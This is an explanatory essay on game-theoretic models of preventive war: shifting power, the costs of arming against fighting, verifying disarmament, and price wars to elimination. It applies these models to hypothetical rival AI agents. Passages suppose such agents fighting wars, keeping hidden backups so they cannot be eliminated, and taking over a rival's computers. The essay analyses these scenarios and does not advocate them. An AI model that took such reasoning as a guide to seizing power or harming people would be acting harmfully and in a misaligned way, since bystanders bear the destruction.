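Fearon's condition holds only if A cannot pay B more than one year's yield in advance. In the example with a 1% discount rate, B would accept peace if A could borrow about 1.5 years' yield and hand it over together with the first year's. After repaying the loan, A would still be 0.4 units better off than if they had fought. At 0.01%, A would need to borrow almost 200 years' yield. A lender might hesitate for the same reason as B, since A will soon be strong enough to refuse repayment.

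A might instead find a way to bind itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a side that is about to gain a decisive advantage over a rival who does not know whether it is aggressive. In one equilibrium, both aggressive and restrained types agree in advance to a penalty for exploiting the advantage. Neither type then exploits it, and the rival does not attack. The stronger side must be unable to escape the penalty later, which may be difficult to arrange if its advantage is decisive.

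Economic ties might give the weaker side a way to impose such a penalty. In *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, Dong and Huang (2026) registered an experiment in which the declining player can use sanctions. They expect close integration to keep the peace, because the threat of severe sanctions would restrain the rising player, but a medium level to lead to war. A more direct remedy is for A to give up some sources of its new strength. Fearon's condition rules out this option because it treats the shift in power as fixed.

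The condition also assumes that A takes all the gains from peace once it is stronger. Powell analysed a version in which the declining side keeps those gains and war does permanent damage. A small rise in A's chance of victory is then not enough to make B prefer war, even if B's δ is very close to 1. If war destroyed 20% of all future output, the rise would have to exceed 25 percentage points.

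## A rival that keeps growing stronger

In Fearon's model, the rising side grows stronger once and then stops. Real growth often continues for decades, too slowly to alarm anyone in a single year. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) gives a condition for war that applies to many patterns of growth, by comparing each period with the next. Colin Krainin later showed that slow growth can also cause war if it lasts, though whether it does depends heavily on how patient the two sides are.

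### Powell's condition

A is again the rising side, and the prize yields 1 unit a year. War permanently destroys a share L of all future output, and the winner takes what is left. The present value of the whole yield is V = 1/(1 − δ). A side's expected payoff from war, W, is p(1 − L)V for A and (1 − p)(1 − L)V for B.

1. B can secure W_B by fighting this year.
2. If B waits, A can give it at most this year's whole yield, 1 unit.
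3. Next year A will be able to secure a higher war payoff, W_A′. B won't believe any promise by A to accept less than that, so the most A can credibly leave B from then on is V − W_A′.
4. B therefore fights if W_B > 1 + δ(V − W_A′).

Since V = 1 + δV, step 4 is the same as

δW_A′ − W_A > V − (W_A + W_B).

The left-hand side is how much A's war payoff rises from this year to the next, after discounting next year's value. The right-hand side is the gain from peace, which is what remains of the prize after each side receives as much as it could get by fighting. War follows when the rise is larger than the gain.

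Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, the discount rate is 5% and war destroys a share L = 10% of output. The prize is worth 21 units, each side can secure 9.45 by fighting, and avoiding war saves 2.1. Powell's condition for war then holds if A's chance of victory is about to jump from 50% to more than 64% within a year. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the jump needed to cause war falls to L/(1 − L), or about 11 percentage points.

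Step 3 assumes that B gets the best terms A could credibly offer. If the condition holds, no bargaining procedure can prevent war. War is still possible when the condition fails, because A may offer B worse terms.

The condition never holds between rivals of constant strength. Their war payoffs are the same every year, so the left-hand side is negative, but the gain from peace is always at least zero. Powell uses this to explain why sufficiently patient players in a repeated game always have an efficient equilibrium.

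### Sudden shifts

The same condition also applies to conflicts that aren't races between two powers, such as coups. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a rich elite considers a coup during a recession, when it has little to lose by overthrowing the government. The poor majority would promise years of low taxes to prevent it. But the economy will probably recover next year, and once the threat of a coup is gone, the majority will want to raise taxes again. The elite therefore stages the coup during the recession.

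Powell later extended the argument to the advantage of striking first. A side that waits gives its rival the chance to attack first, which shifts power toward the rival. In the earlier example, A wins 75% of the time if it strikes first and 45% if B does, a gap of 30 percentage points. Very patient rivals facing that gap could keep the peace only if a war would permanently destroy at least 23% of output.

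Concessions can shift power too, if the thing conceded is useful in war. An AI agent that handed over a data centre might face a stronger rival with a further demand the next day. In a 1996 paper, Fearon found that this does not lead to war if A's chance of victory rises smoothly with each concession. A makes a series of demands that each leave B indifferent between fighting and giving way, and B gives way every time. War becomes a danger when a concession, such as a mountain pass, makes A's chance of victory jump. In Fearon's version, any jump is enough if the rivals are patient, because the losses from war are temporary. With permanent damage, Powell finds that the jump must exceed L/(1 − L).

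The strongest statistical evidence for the mechanism comes from American state politics, where a party can lose control of a legislature by losing a few seats in one election. Rui de Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto when their hold on power was weak. This veto lets a governor reject individual spending items. They accepted a less flexible budget process to restrain their successors.

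It is less clear that military power shifts this fast. Powell suspected that differences in economic growth change the balance between states too slowly to cause war in this way, though he admitted that nobody knows what numbers to put into such a simple model. He also noted that a state hit by an economic shock can limit the loss of military power by spending a larger share of its remaining resources on arms.

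### Slow growth over many years

Krainin (2015) derived a condition that bears on this doubt. It implies that fairly slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist, and that there may be a delay before a shift causes war. He presented the result as a link between bargaining models and power transition theory, an older school that traces major wars to long-term changes in national strength.

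The reason slow shifts matter is that A does not have to fight next year. It can wait T years, until its chance of victory has risen from p₀ to p_T, and fight then. Any peace must therefore be worth at least δᵀ times that later war payoff to A today. If this amount and B's present war payoff add up to more than the whole prize, no lasting peace can satisfy both sides. With permanent damage, that happens when

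δᵀp_T − p₀ > L/(1 − L).

With T = 1 this is Powell's condition. Now suppose that war destroys 10% of output and A's chance of winning rises by one point a year for 30 years, from 50% to 80%. One point a year is far below the 11 points that a single-year comparison requires. But at a discount rate of 0.1%, the left-hand side over 30 years is 0.28, well above the threshold of 0.11, so peace cannot last. At 1% it is 0.09, and B could still accept peace if A offered generous enough terms. As r approaches zero, only the total size of the rise matters.

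### A speed limit

The result so far assumes that B gets the best possible terms. Suppose instead that A takes all the later gains from peace, leaving B with exactly what it could get by fighting. The following calculation is new but keeps Powell's assumptions about war. It also assumes that the two sides bargain continuously and that r is a continuously compounded rate.

1. Fighting now is worth (1 − p)(1 − L)/r to B, which is equivalent to an income of (1 − p)(1 − L) a year.
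2. While B waits, A can give it at most 1 unit a year. Waiting therefore gains B at most 1 − (1 − p)(1 − L) a year.
3. If A's chance of victory rises by v a year, the value of B's option to fight falls by v(1 − L)/r a year.
4. B is willing to wait only if the loss in step 3 is no larger than the gain in step 2, which simplifies to

v ≤ r[p + L/(1 − L)].

If war does no permanent damage, the limit is v ≤ rp. A's chance of victory can then grow by no more than a fraction r of its current level each year. A rise from 50% to 60% must take at least ln(0.6/0.5)/r years:

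| Discount rate r | Shortest peaceful rise, no permanent damage | Shortest peaceful rise, war destroys 10% of output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.1% | 182 years | 152 years |
| 0.01% | 1,823 years | 1,515 years |

The middle row is easy to check. With r at 0.1% and no permanent damage, fighting at the start at even odds is worth 500 years of yield to B. B could instead take the entire yield for 182 years and then fight with a 40% chance of winning. The 182 years of yield have a present value of 167 and the later war has a present value of 333, which add up to 500, so B is indifferent between the two options. If its rival's rise were any faster, B would prefer to fight at the start.

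Greater destruction relaxes the limit surprisingly little. Even if war destroyed half of all future output, very patient rivals, with a discount rate of 0.01%, would need 645 years. A will later use the threat of destruction to offer B less, as it does with the cost of war in Fearon's model.

The limit also shows how war can come after a delay. Suppose that A's chance of victory equals its share of the two sides' combined capabilities, and that A's capabilities grow 5% a year faster than B's. The discount rate is 1%, war destroys 10% of output and A starts with a 1% chance of winning. At first A's chance rises very slowly in absolute terms, and A can concede enough to B to keep the peace. After nearly 22 years A's chance is still only 2.9%, but it is now rising faster than the limit, so B attacks.

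Both sides can foresee this war from the beginning, but they postpone it because each year of peace delays the destruction. A compensates B and keeps the rest of what the delay saves.

### Patient agents and frequent offers

A discount factor can be near 1 because the agent is patient, caring almost as much about next year as about this one, or because the next period arrives very soon. Of these two causes, only patience makes a rival's slow growth dangerous.

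Suppose two pairs of evenly matched rivals differ only in their discount rates and how often they exchange offers. In each pair, A's chance of victory is rising by one point a year, and war does no permanent damage. The first pair discounts at 5% a year and exchanges offers every day. The second discounts at 0.0137% a year and exchanges offers once a year. Both pairs have a δ of about 0.99986 per period. The speed limit is 2.5 points a year for the first pair, so peace is possible, but only about 0.007 points a year for the second, so B fights.

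Greater patience reduces the discounting between offers and leaves the growth between offers unchanged, but shorter periods reduce both in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out. AI agents that could exchange a thousand offers a second would therefore not be more prone to preventive war because of their speed. Rapid bargaining would also not help much against a real jump in strength, such as a weapon that becomes usable overnight, because A could hand over very little in the moments before the jump.

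If an agent's discount factor is fixed per computing step, faster hardware would make the agent less patient in calendar time and raise the speed limit. For example, an agent with a δ of 0.99 per step discounts a calendar year 24 times as heavily if it takes a step every hour instead of every day.

### Who keeps the gains from peace

The speed limit depends on A's ability to take everything that peace saves. In the handbook chapter where Powell works through this case, A has that ability because it makes every offer and B can only accept or fight. Since A keeps the savings, it always wants to make an offer B will accept, but it cannot offer more than the current year's yield. War is therefore most likely in a year when the yield is low.

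Suppose instead that B can count on a share s of the gains from peace even after it has become the weaker side. A procedure in which the two sides took turns to make offers might give it one. With r near zero, the years before the shift hardly count, so B compares its permanent income under the two options. Fighting at the start gives it (1 − p₀)(1 − L) a year. Peace eventually gives it (1 − p_T)(1 − L) + sL. B prefers peace as long as

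p_T − p₀ ≤ sL/(1 − L).

If war destroys 10% of output and B keeps half the gains, peace survives a rise of up to 5.6 percentage points, even if it happens overnight. If B keeps all the gains, the limit is 11 points, as in Powell's condition. If B keeps nothing, very patient rivals can tolerate no rise at all.

For larger rises, time still helps. The general requirement is that a rise from p₀ to p_T takes at least

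(1/r) × ln{[p_T + (1 − s)L/(1 − L)] / [p₀ + L/(1 − L)]}

years. With 10% destruction and an even split of the gains, a rise from 50% to 60% needs 1.4 years at a discount rate of 5%, but 702 years at 0.01%. That is less than half the 1,515 years needed when A keeps everything. If B keeps all the gains, the logarithm is negative and the rise can be as fast as A likes.

So the way rivals divide the gains later can matter more than how destructive war would be. Raising L from 10% to 20% doesn't help very patient rivals if s is zero, whereas raising s from zero to a half lets them survive a sudden shift of several points. But B needs its share to be secure even once A is strong enough to demand different rules.

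### Why some rivals rise peacefully

These formulas seem to predict war in many historical cases where a power rose peacefully. Britain gave up influence in the Western Hemisphere during the nineteenth century, when American power was growing fastest, without fighting a preventive war. Japan's growth in the 1980s was also peaceful.

Kim and Morrow argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992) that a rising state presses for changes whenever it expects to gain from them, and that rivals who see the shift coming grant those changes as they go, so grievances never build up. In their model, war comes from differences in how the two sides judge the changing risks of fighting, and a predictable shift alone gives neither side a reason to fight. Their argument works well when the shift is below the speed limit, because each year's terms can then match that year's balance of power. Above the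 limit, B needs more compensation than a year's yield can provide, and foreseeing the shift makes B fight sooner.

A state with a growing economy must also spend on arms to turn that growth into military strength. In *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) change an earlier model of Powell's so that the rising side must pay to arm and can do so repeatedly. They find that long, slow shifts can cause preventive war even when both sides are fully informed, which supports Krainin. But they also find that some rapid shifts that led to war in earlier models can end in a "grand bargain", which the declining side's threat helps enforce. The British case fits this account reasonably well, although a single case can fit many models.

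The rising side might also limit its own growth. States do create demilitarised zones and abandon weapons programmes to avoid being attacked, and Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't limit themselves like this more often. A rise that would cause war if it took ten years might not if it took twenty, so A could sometimes avoid war by slowing down. If the rivals are very patient, A may have to delay its rise by centuries, and would have to give up a great deal.

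In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) raise a more basic objection. In Powell's and Fearon's models of shifting power between states, war solves the commitment problem by eliminating one side. But of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, 67 ended without total military victory. If A survives and starts growing again, B has fought a war and still faces the same problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev conclude that large, rapid shifts are necessary for war but not sufficient. In their own model, which treats war as a series of battles, fighting can end in a settlement because it destroys so much that neither side gains by continuing. The objection is serious for AI agents because a system with hidden backups might be very hard to eliminate.

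### Two AI systems growing at different speeds

Military balances between states usually change by a few points a decade, but AI capabilities change much faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has found that time horizons double over several months.

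Suppose system A's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase each year, while system B's doubles every four months, an eightfold increase. They start level, and each one's chance of winning a conflict equals its share of their combined time horizons. After a year, A's horizon is 26% longer than B's, and its chance of victory has risen from 50% to 55.8%. If A takes all the gains from peace and war does no permanent damage, peace at a 5% discount rate can survive a shift of only about 2.5 points in the first year. Even fairly impatient agents would fight, because peace would require a discount rate of nearly 12%.

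For evenly matched systems, the speed limit allows A's growth rate to exceed B's by at most 2r. At a discount rate of 5%, B's doubling time could be up to about five days longer than A's. At 0.1%, the difference could be at most a little over two hours, and at 0.01%, about 14 minutes.

A time horizon on software tasks does not measure military strength, and METR's findings describe progress at the frontier, not the gap between two rivals. Both doubling times in the example are invented. A tenfold longer horizon might make a system only slightly more likely to win a conflict, particularly if the outcome depended on hardware, energy or physical access. But even if it made the system just 26% stronger, the conclusion would still hold for very patient agents. Those with a discount rate below about 1.2% could not remain at peace, though those with a rate of 5% could.

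It is more sensitive to how the gains are divided and how long A's lead keeps growing. Under the original assumption that strength is proportional to the time horizon, agents with near-zero discount rates could tolerate a rise of 5.6 points if war would destroy 10% of output and B could count on half the gains from peace. A would pass that mark after just under a year. B would have a reason to attack if it expected the gap to keep widening, but not if it expected to catch up before then, for example by copying A's methods.

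An agreement to grow at the same pace would be hard to verify when a difference of minutes in doubling time matters. Very patient systems might do better to agree to share access to new capabilities, which would stop the gap from widening, or to use a bargaining procedure that the stronger system could not later rewrite.

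## Arming forever or fighting once

Powell's condition for war never holds between rivals of constant strength, because peace costs nothing in his model. In practice, each side has to pay for its defences for as long as the other is a threat, but a side that wins a decisive war can stop. Two identical rivals of constant strength may therefore both prefer one war to paying for arms forever, and the more patient they are, the stronger that preference is.

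The world spent about 2.2% of its output on its militaries in 2016, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* (Coe and Dalton, 2023) estimates that arming cost at least three times as much as war between 1960 and 2008. The estimate values each life lost at about 150 times the yearly output per person in the victim's country and uses methods chosen to overstate the cost of war. But the period contains no world war, and wars cost little in total partly because they were rare. The ratio does not show that any particular pair of rivals would have gained by fighting.

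In an early model by Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, conflict was more wasteful when the agents valued the future more, could grow their resources faster, started with more or fought more effectively. The agents could not settle their dispute, so the model does not show when they would choose war over a deal.

### Guns, butter and growth

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) model this choice over two periods in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*. In each period, both sides divide their resources between guns, which only help to win a war, and butter, which both want. They can share the butter peacefully or fight over it. A war in the first period eliminates the loser and leaves the winner with a share φ of the butter. Resources in the second period are γ times whatever survived the first, so γ measures growth.

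Suppose the sides are identical, have already bought their first guns and have 1 unit of butter between them.

1. War leaves φ units now and resources of γφ later. The winner has no rival left and needs no more guns, so war is worth φ(1 + γ) in total.
2. Peace leaves 1 unit now and resources of γ later, but both sides must arm again because the threat of war determines how they share the butter. If they split the gains from avoiding war equally, they spend a share φ/(1 + φ) of their resources on guns. Peace is worth 1 + γ/(1 + φ) in total.
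3. Each side has an even chance of winning, so it expects half of the total either way. Both prefer war when

φ(1 + γ) > 1 + γ/(1 + φ).

If φ is 0.7 and γ is 1, each side expects 0.79 units from peace and 0.70 from war. Raising γ to 4 changes these to 1.68 from peace and 1.75 from war, so faster growth makes the two sides fight.

| Growth factor γ | Lowest φ at which war pays | Most that war can destroy |
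|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 22% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 36% |
| Extremely large | 0.62 | 38% |

Growth makes victory more valuable because the winner has more resources to use without arming. But it also increases the loss from war, because butter that the war destroys cannot grow. When γ is very large, the first period hardly matters, and the sides compare having a share φ of the later resources and no need for guns after a war with having all of them but spending part on guns without one. War is better only if φ is greater than 1/(1 + φ), which requires φ to be above about 0.62, so no amount of growth can make a war worthwhile if it leaves a smaller share than that.

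The formula contains no discount factor, but adding one only requires multiplying the growth factor γ by δ. A growth factor of 4 with a δ of 0.25 has the same effect as a growth factor of 1 with no discounting. Patience therefore makes war more attractive in the same way growth does, up to the same limit.

The model probably overstates the savings from victory. With φ at 0.7, both sides spend 41% of their second-period resources on guns, while the world actually spends 2.2%.

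### The discount factor at which war pays

A two-period model is too short to represent agents that expect to last indefinitely. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, extended the argument to rivals who compete for a prize worth Y in every period. The two sides together spend E on arms each period. War destroys an amount D once and eliminates the loser. The winner then collects the whole prize each period without arming.

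1. Once the sides have paid for this period's arms, peace gives them Y now and Y − E in every later period.
2. War gives them Y − D now and Y in every later period.
3. War therefore saves E in every later period, which is worth Eδ/(1 − δ) today, and costs D.
4. The saving is larger than the cost when δ is above

δ* = D/(E + D).

With one-year periods, the saving is simply E/r. Suppose two rivals spend 2.2% of their joint yield on arms, as the world does:

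| Yearly rate r | Largest one-time loss worth accepting to end arming |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.44 years of yield |
| 1% | 2.2 years |
| 0.01% | 220 years |

At the lowest discount rate, it would be worth accepting almost any temporary damage, such as a long delay in expanding into space.

This kind of war can happen even if neither side is declining. Borrowing could prevent war in Fearon's model of a single power shift, but it can't here, because peace leaves the two sides with less in total than war does. No payment from one side to the other can give both what they expect from fighting, so the bargaining range is empty.

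Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, states as a general rule that the costs of peace are enough to cause war only if they exceed the costs of war. He argues that the expense of maintaining the balance of power with Iraq explains the American invasion of 2003. He also concludes that when power is shifting, at least one side expects war to leave it worse off, but a war to escape the costs of peace can leave both sides better off in expectation. An outsider who deters such a war by raising its costs, without lowering the costs of peace, may therefore leave both sides worse off. But this calculation covers only the two belligerents, and people living among two warring AI systems would suffer much of the destruction and might get none of the savings.

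So far, E has been fixed. When McBride and Skaperdas let each side choose its own arms, patience also increased spending on them, because victory secures the entire future. If war destroys half of one period's prize, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles the arms each side buys. With the most effective weapons the model allows, each side does better by fighting at any δ above about 0.44. But the same formula implies that at a δ of 0.9, each side spends 2.4 times the period's whole prize on arms, every period. No real rivals could keep that up, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

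### Splitting or flipping

McBride and Skaperdas tested the threshold on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each pair competed for 100 points per round, and each player paid 30 points for arms. If both chose to "split", they shared the prize and each netted 20 points. If either chose to "flip", they fought. Fighting destroyed 30 points, and the computer picked a winner at random. The winner netted 40 points in that round and the loser lost 30. In every later round that took place, the winner received all 100 points and the loser nothing.

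Total arming cost 60 points a round and fighting destroyed 30, so δ* was 30/90, or 1/3. The continuation probability was 0, 0.5 or 0.75:

| Continuation probability | Expected points each from settling | Expected points each from fighting | Players who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

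In Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma experiment, which used the same three probabilities, cooperation rose with the chance of another round. In this experiment, the share of players who chose to settle fell from 73% to 37% to 34% as that chance rose. The contrast is good evidence that the effect of a longer future on cooperation depends on whether victory lasts. Tingley had also found more fighting with a longer future, but in his game that result depended on a shift in power.

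Fighting was worth 15 points more than settling at a continuation probability of 0.5 and 75 points more at 0.75, but the number of students who chose to fight barely rose. Fear of losing may partly explain this, because a fight always left one player 30 points down with no future earnings. The order of the games may also have mattered. The share who fought rose from 51% to 73% in a session where the probability increased over time, but it was about the same at 0.5 and 0.75 in the other sessions.

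Confusion seems to have played a part too. After the experiment, 52 of the students said they had been more likely to fight when the game was likely to continue, and could explain why. Of these, 35 had fought more often at both higher probabilities of continuation than at 0, compared with 4 of the other 20. The question may have prompted some of the explanations. Still, agents that calculate more carefully than students might follow the theory more closely.

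The design also left out the main way patience supports peace. Each player made one choice per game, which applied to every later round. Players could not disarm, make offers or retaliate. The experiment therefore shows that people will accept losses to gamble on a lasting advantage, but it cannot show whether they would have made peace with smaller losses if the rules had allowed it.

### When the damage lasts

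The threshold depends on the assumption that war destroys something only once. If the loss D recurs in every period, for example because the war ruins land or kills people whose work no one can replace, the comparison changes:

1. War is now worth (Y − D)/(1 − δ) to the two sides together.
2. Peace is still worth Y now and Y − E in every later period.
3. War costs D/(1 − δ) and saves Eδ/(1 − δ), so it pays only when

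δE > D.

As δ approaches 1, this becomes E > D. Patience therefore leads to war only if arming costs more per period than the recurring loss. With the 60 points of arming in the experiment, the thresholds would be:

| Size of the loss | Lowest δ for war if the loss happens once | Lowest δ for war if it recurs every period |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 0.50 | War never pays |
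| 90 | 0.60 | War never pays |

The same rule explains the limit in Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model. Output that war destroys in the first period cannot grow into later output, so the loss is permanent. When growth is very fast, war is better than peace only if it destroys a smaller share of resources than the two sides would divert to guns in peacetime.

If two rivals each spend 2.2% of their output on arms, a war that permanently destroyed more than 2.2% of their output would never be worthwhile, however patient they were. It would be hard to eliminate a major power while destroying so little. War could more easily be worthwhile if arming took up far more of the rivals' resources, or if one rival could win by taking over the other's computers without damaging them.

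Most wars would cause both a one-time loss and a permanent one. Suppose a war destroyed five years' output once and 1% of all future output. Saving the 2.2% of output spent on arms would justify the war only at discount rates below about 0.24%, so agents with a rate of 0.01% would fight and those with a rate of 1% would not.

E also includes only the spending that victory ends. A winner may still need to guard against other rivals, or against the defeated one if it left hidden backups. If half of the arms spending in the last example had to continue after victory, war would be worth fighting only at discount rates below about 0.02%. This objection matters because Leventoğlu and Slantchev found that most wars between states have ended without total victory.

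### Destruction that grows with arms

It is also unrealistic to assume that war destroys the same amount however heavily armed the two sides are. Smith, Houser and colleagues point out in *The Costs of Conflict* that this assumption treats a fist fight as being as destructive as a battle with tanks and missiles. More arms make peace more expensive, which encourages war, but they also make war more destructive, which discourages it. In their model the two effects cancel out, so the amount of arms no longer affects whether war or peace is the better option.

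They tested this with 108 students at George Mason University, who competed for 100 points a round with a continuation probability of 0.75. Each player bought up to five units of arms and then chose whether to cooperate or fight. Players who cooperated had to pay for their arms again in every round, but a fight ended that expense. In some treatments each unit of arms destroyed 10 points of the prize if the players fought, and in others fighting destroyed 10 points in total. The loss recurred in every round, so the rule δE > D gives the predictions:

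| Destruction per round | Price of a unit of arms | Prediction | Average units per player | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per unit of arms | 10 | Peace | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| 10 points per unit of arms | 30 | War | 1.99 | 55% |
| Always 10 points | 10 | War | 3.85 | 72.4% |
| Always 10 points | 30 | War | 2.65 | 69% |

In the first treatment, each unit of arms costs 10 points a round to maintain, and ending that cost is worth 7.5 points a round after discounting. Fighting destroys 10 points a round for each unit, so it is never worthwhile. Tripling the price of arms raises the savings to 22.5 points a round for each unit, which makes fighting worthwhile even though the players buy fewer arms.

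Much of the fall in fighting from 72.4% to 37.5% may have occurred because people fight less when war does more damage. Pairs in the first treatment bought about six units between them, so a fight would have destroyed roughly 60 points a round, but only 10 in the comparison treatment. The difference therefore doesn't isolate the effect of linking destruction to arms. Smith and colleagues also kept the continuation probability constant, so they did not test patience directly.

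What AI agents spend on arms might be only weakly linked to how much a war between them would destroy. Most of the spending might go on detecting intrusions and keeping spare copies, which costs money in peacetime but destroys nothing in a war. These defences would give patient rivals a stronger reason to fight than equally expensive missiles would.

### Disarming under threat

Patient rivals have an obvious alternative to both war and endless arming, which is to disarm and threaten to rearm if either side cheats. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, calculate when this is possible. Two disarmed countries each get half of the prize. If one secretly builds even a tiny force, it can take everything for one period. Both then arm in every later period, each spending a quarter of the prize on arms and keeping a quarter. Disarmament survives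 when

1/2 ≥ (1 − δ) + δ/4,

which requires a δ of at least 2/3. Less patient countries can still limit their arms. At a δ of 0.5, each needs to spend only about 3% of the prize to keep the other honest, compared with 25% if they met only once.

This result is an example of the folk theorem, and it no longer holds when the winner of a war can eliminate the loser. In the same model, the chance to do so arises at random. Suppose that war destroys 20% of one period's prize, and that a victor who eliminates the loser gives up the equivalent of another five periods' prizes. Countries can then remain disarmed if δ is between about 0.67 and 0.81. Below that range, they need some arms to deter cheating. Above it, they value permanent control so much that they go to war as soon as elimination becomes possible. Moderately patient rivals are therefore the most peaceful. If eliminating the loser requires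 giving up less than 2.8 periods' prizes, lasting disarmament is impossible at any δ.

Caro-Burnett and colleagues also consider the case where elimination is temporary because the defeated country eventually recovers. They find that the rivals may then go through repeated cycles of peace, war and recovery, and they think this fits history better than permanent disarmament or one final war.

Complete disarmament may be dangerous, because a small hidden force gives the greatest advantage against an unarmed rival. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, finds that states can limit their arms only so far before one of them would prefer to attack. Paying for arms to deter an attack also makes peace less valuable to a state. This gives the state more reason to attack, so its rival must arm more in turn.

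### Verifying disarmament

AI agents might avoid the cost of arming if they could check that their rivals had disarmed, but states have rarely managed this. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why, because a state could let inspectors in. But inspections also reveal the state's weaknesses. An agreement has to make cheating visible without giving the inspecting side a military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

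Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq no longer had weapons programmes to hide, but its obstruction kept others from being sure of that and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. But the great powers limited the construction of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. The Cold War superpowers also mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

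The model behind this argument shows how good detection must be. Suppose that honouring an agreement is worth up to s a year to a potential cheater, that secretly acquiring new arms would be worth g a year, and that the attempt itself costs very little. In each period, an attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. The agreement holds when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]s ≥ λg.

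If g is four times s and λ is 10%, the other side must detect at least a third of failed attempts to deter cheating. If λ is above 25%, even detecting every failed attempt is not enough. Patience does not help, because it multiplies the value of honouring the agreement and of cheating by the same factor. Whether the agreement holds depends on how quickly a cheater could succeed compared with how quickly its rival could react.

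Arms control between AI agents looks difficult, because a data centre that does scientific research one hour could launch cyberattacks the next. Inspection may also reveal more than it does between states, since an agent that let a rival examine its code might show the rival how to manipulate or copy it. According to an article on AI verification in War on the Rocks, some arms agreements depend on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. Rivals racing for a lasting monopoly may be unwilling to accept either.

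AI agents might have an advantage over states because they could jointly build an inspector that examined each side's systems, reported only whether they complied with the agreement and then erased everything else it had learned. Each side could then show that it was complying without giving away military secrets, which human inspectors can't credibly promise to forget. But the inspector could examine only the hardware it knew about. Limits on the largest data centres might be easier to enforce, because their power use and heat are hard to hide, as warships were.

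Patient rivals would have a strong reason to solve these problems. McBride and Skaperdas note that valuing the future also encourages investment in courts and other institutions that could enforce disarmament. At a discount rate of 0.01%, ending arms spending of 2.2% without a war would be worth 220 years of yield to the two sides. But even inexpensive verification might not remove the incentive to fight. Inspections that cost 0.1% of output a year would have a present value of ten years' yield at that rate, so a war would still be the better option if it did less temporary damage than that, but not if it permanently destroyed more than 0.1% of output.

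## Rivals whose relative strength fluctuates

Power often shifts back and forth between rivals without a steady trend, so neither can expect to stay ahead. The economist Thomas Wiseman proved that, in his model of such rivalries, sufficiently patient rivals go to war almost at once and fight until at most one remains, even though each could wait for its turn as the stronger side.

### Price wars to the finish

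In *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, Wiseman (2017) studies firms that can drive each other into bankruptcy. One example is a price war from 1824 to 1826 between two steamboat companies carrying passengers between New Jersey and Manhattan. At one point the Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, charged nothing for the trip and included a free dinner. Its rival had far less money and collapsed.

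The model is an ordinary repeated game between competing firms, except that each firm has a level of financial strength, which everyone can see and which rises and falls partly by chance. A firm that earns too little for too long may go bankrupt and leave the market for good. Any firm can start a price war by setting its price so low that no firm makes a profit, and keeping it there until either it or all its rivals have gone bankrupt. The stronger a firm is, the more likely it is to outlast the others.

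The theorem depends on three conditions about strength:

- Elimination is possible. A firm can keep its rivals' profits low enough to bankrupt them eventually, without making its own bankruptcy certain.
- Elimination is avoidable. Firms that cooperate and share the profits do not go bankrupt.
- Strength keeps moving among all its levels. A firm that stays in business will at some point be near the top of the range and at another point near the bottom.

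If sole control is also valuable enough compared with cooperation, then as δ approaches 1, every equilibrium contains an almost immediate price war that leaves one surviving firm, or none if the last two go bankrupt in the same period.

"Almost immediate" refers to discounted time. At an annual discount rate of 0.01%, the next ten years account for about 0.1% of the future's present value, so very patient firms could cooperate for some years without contradicting the theorem. But Wiseman largely rules this out in the simplest kind of price competition, where customers all buy from the cheapest firm. Under mild extra assumptions, profits in such a market stay close to zero as long as two firms remain.

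His historical evidence consists of selected cases. For example, bankruptcies and mergers reduced the number of major American airlines from ten in 2000 to four. Many other industries have had several stable firms for a long time, which he attributes to either impatience or the threat of new competitors.

### Why the rivals' claims exceed the prize

A simplified example, not Wiseman's own, illustrates the argument. Two AI agents, A and B, share a prize that yields 1 unit a year, all of which would go to a sole survivor. Whichever agent leads has a 70% chance of winning a war. A leads now, and the lead has a 1% chance of changing hands each year. War is quick and does no damage.

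1. A can fight now, which is worth an average of 0.7 units a year.
2. B can wait until it leads and then fight. The wait lasts a century on average, but at a discount rate of 0.01% this lowers the value of the later war by only about 1%. B's plan is therefore worth about 0.69 units a year.
3. Together the two agents can secure 1.39 units a year, but there is only 1 unit to share.

No peaceful arrangement can give both agents what each could get by fighting while it is ahead. B would promise A most of the prize forever to prevent a war now. But once B leads, it will do better by fighting than by keeping the promise. A can foresee this, so it attacks while it is still ahead.

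The folk theorem does not apply here because it relies on future rewards and punishments, and a firm that is about to disappear cannot reward or punish anyone. Game theorists have extended the theorem to games whose conditions change over time, but only if very patient players can reach the same payoffs from every starting point. Bankruptcy violates that requirement because a bankrupt firm gets nothing from then on, however patient it is.

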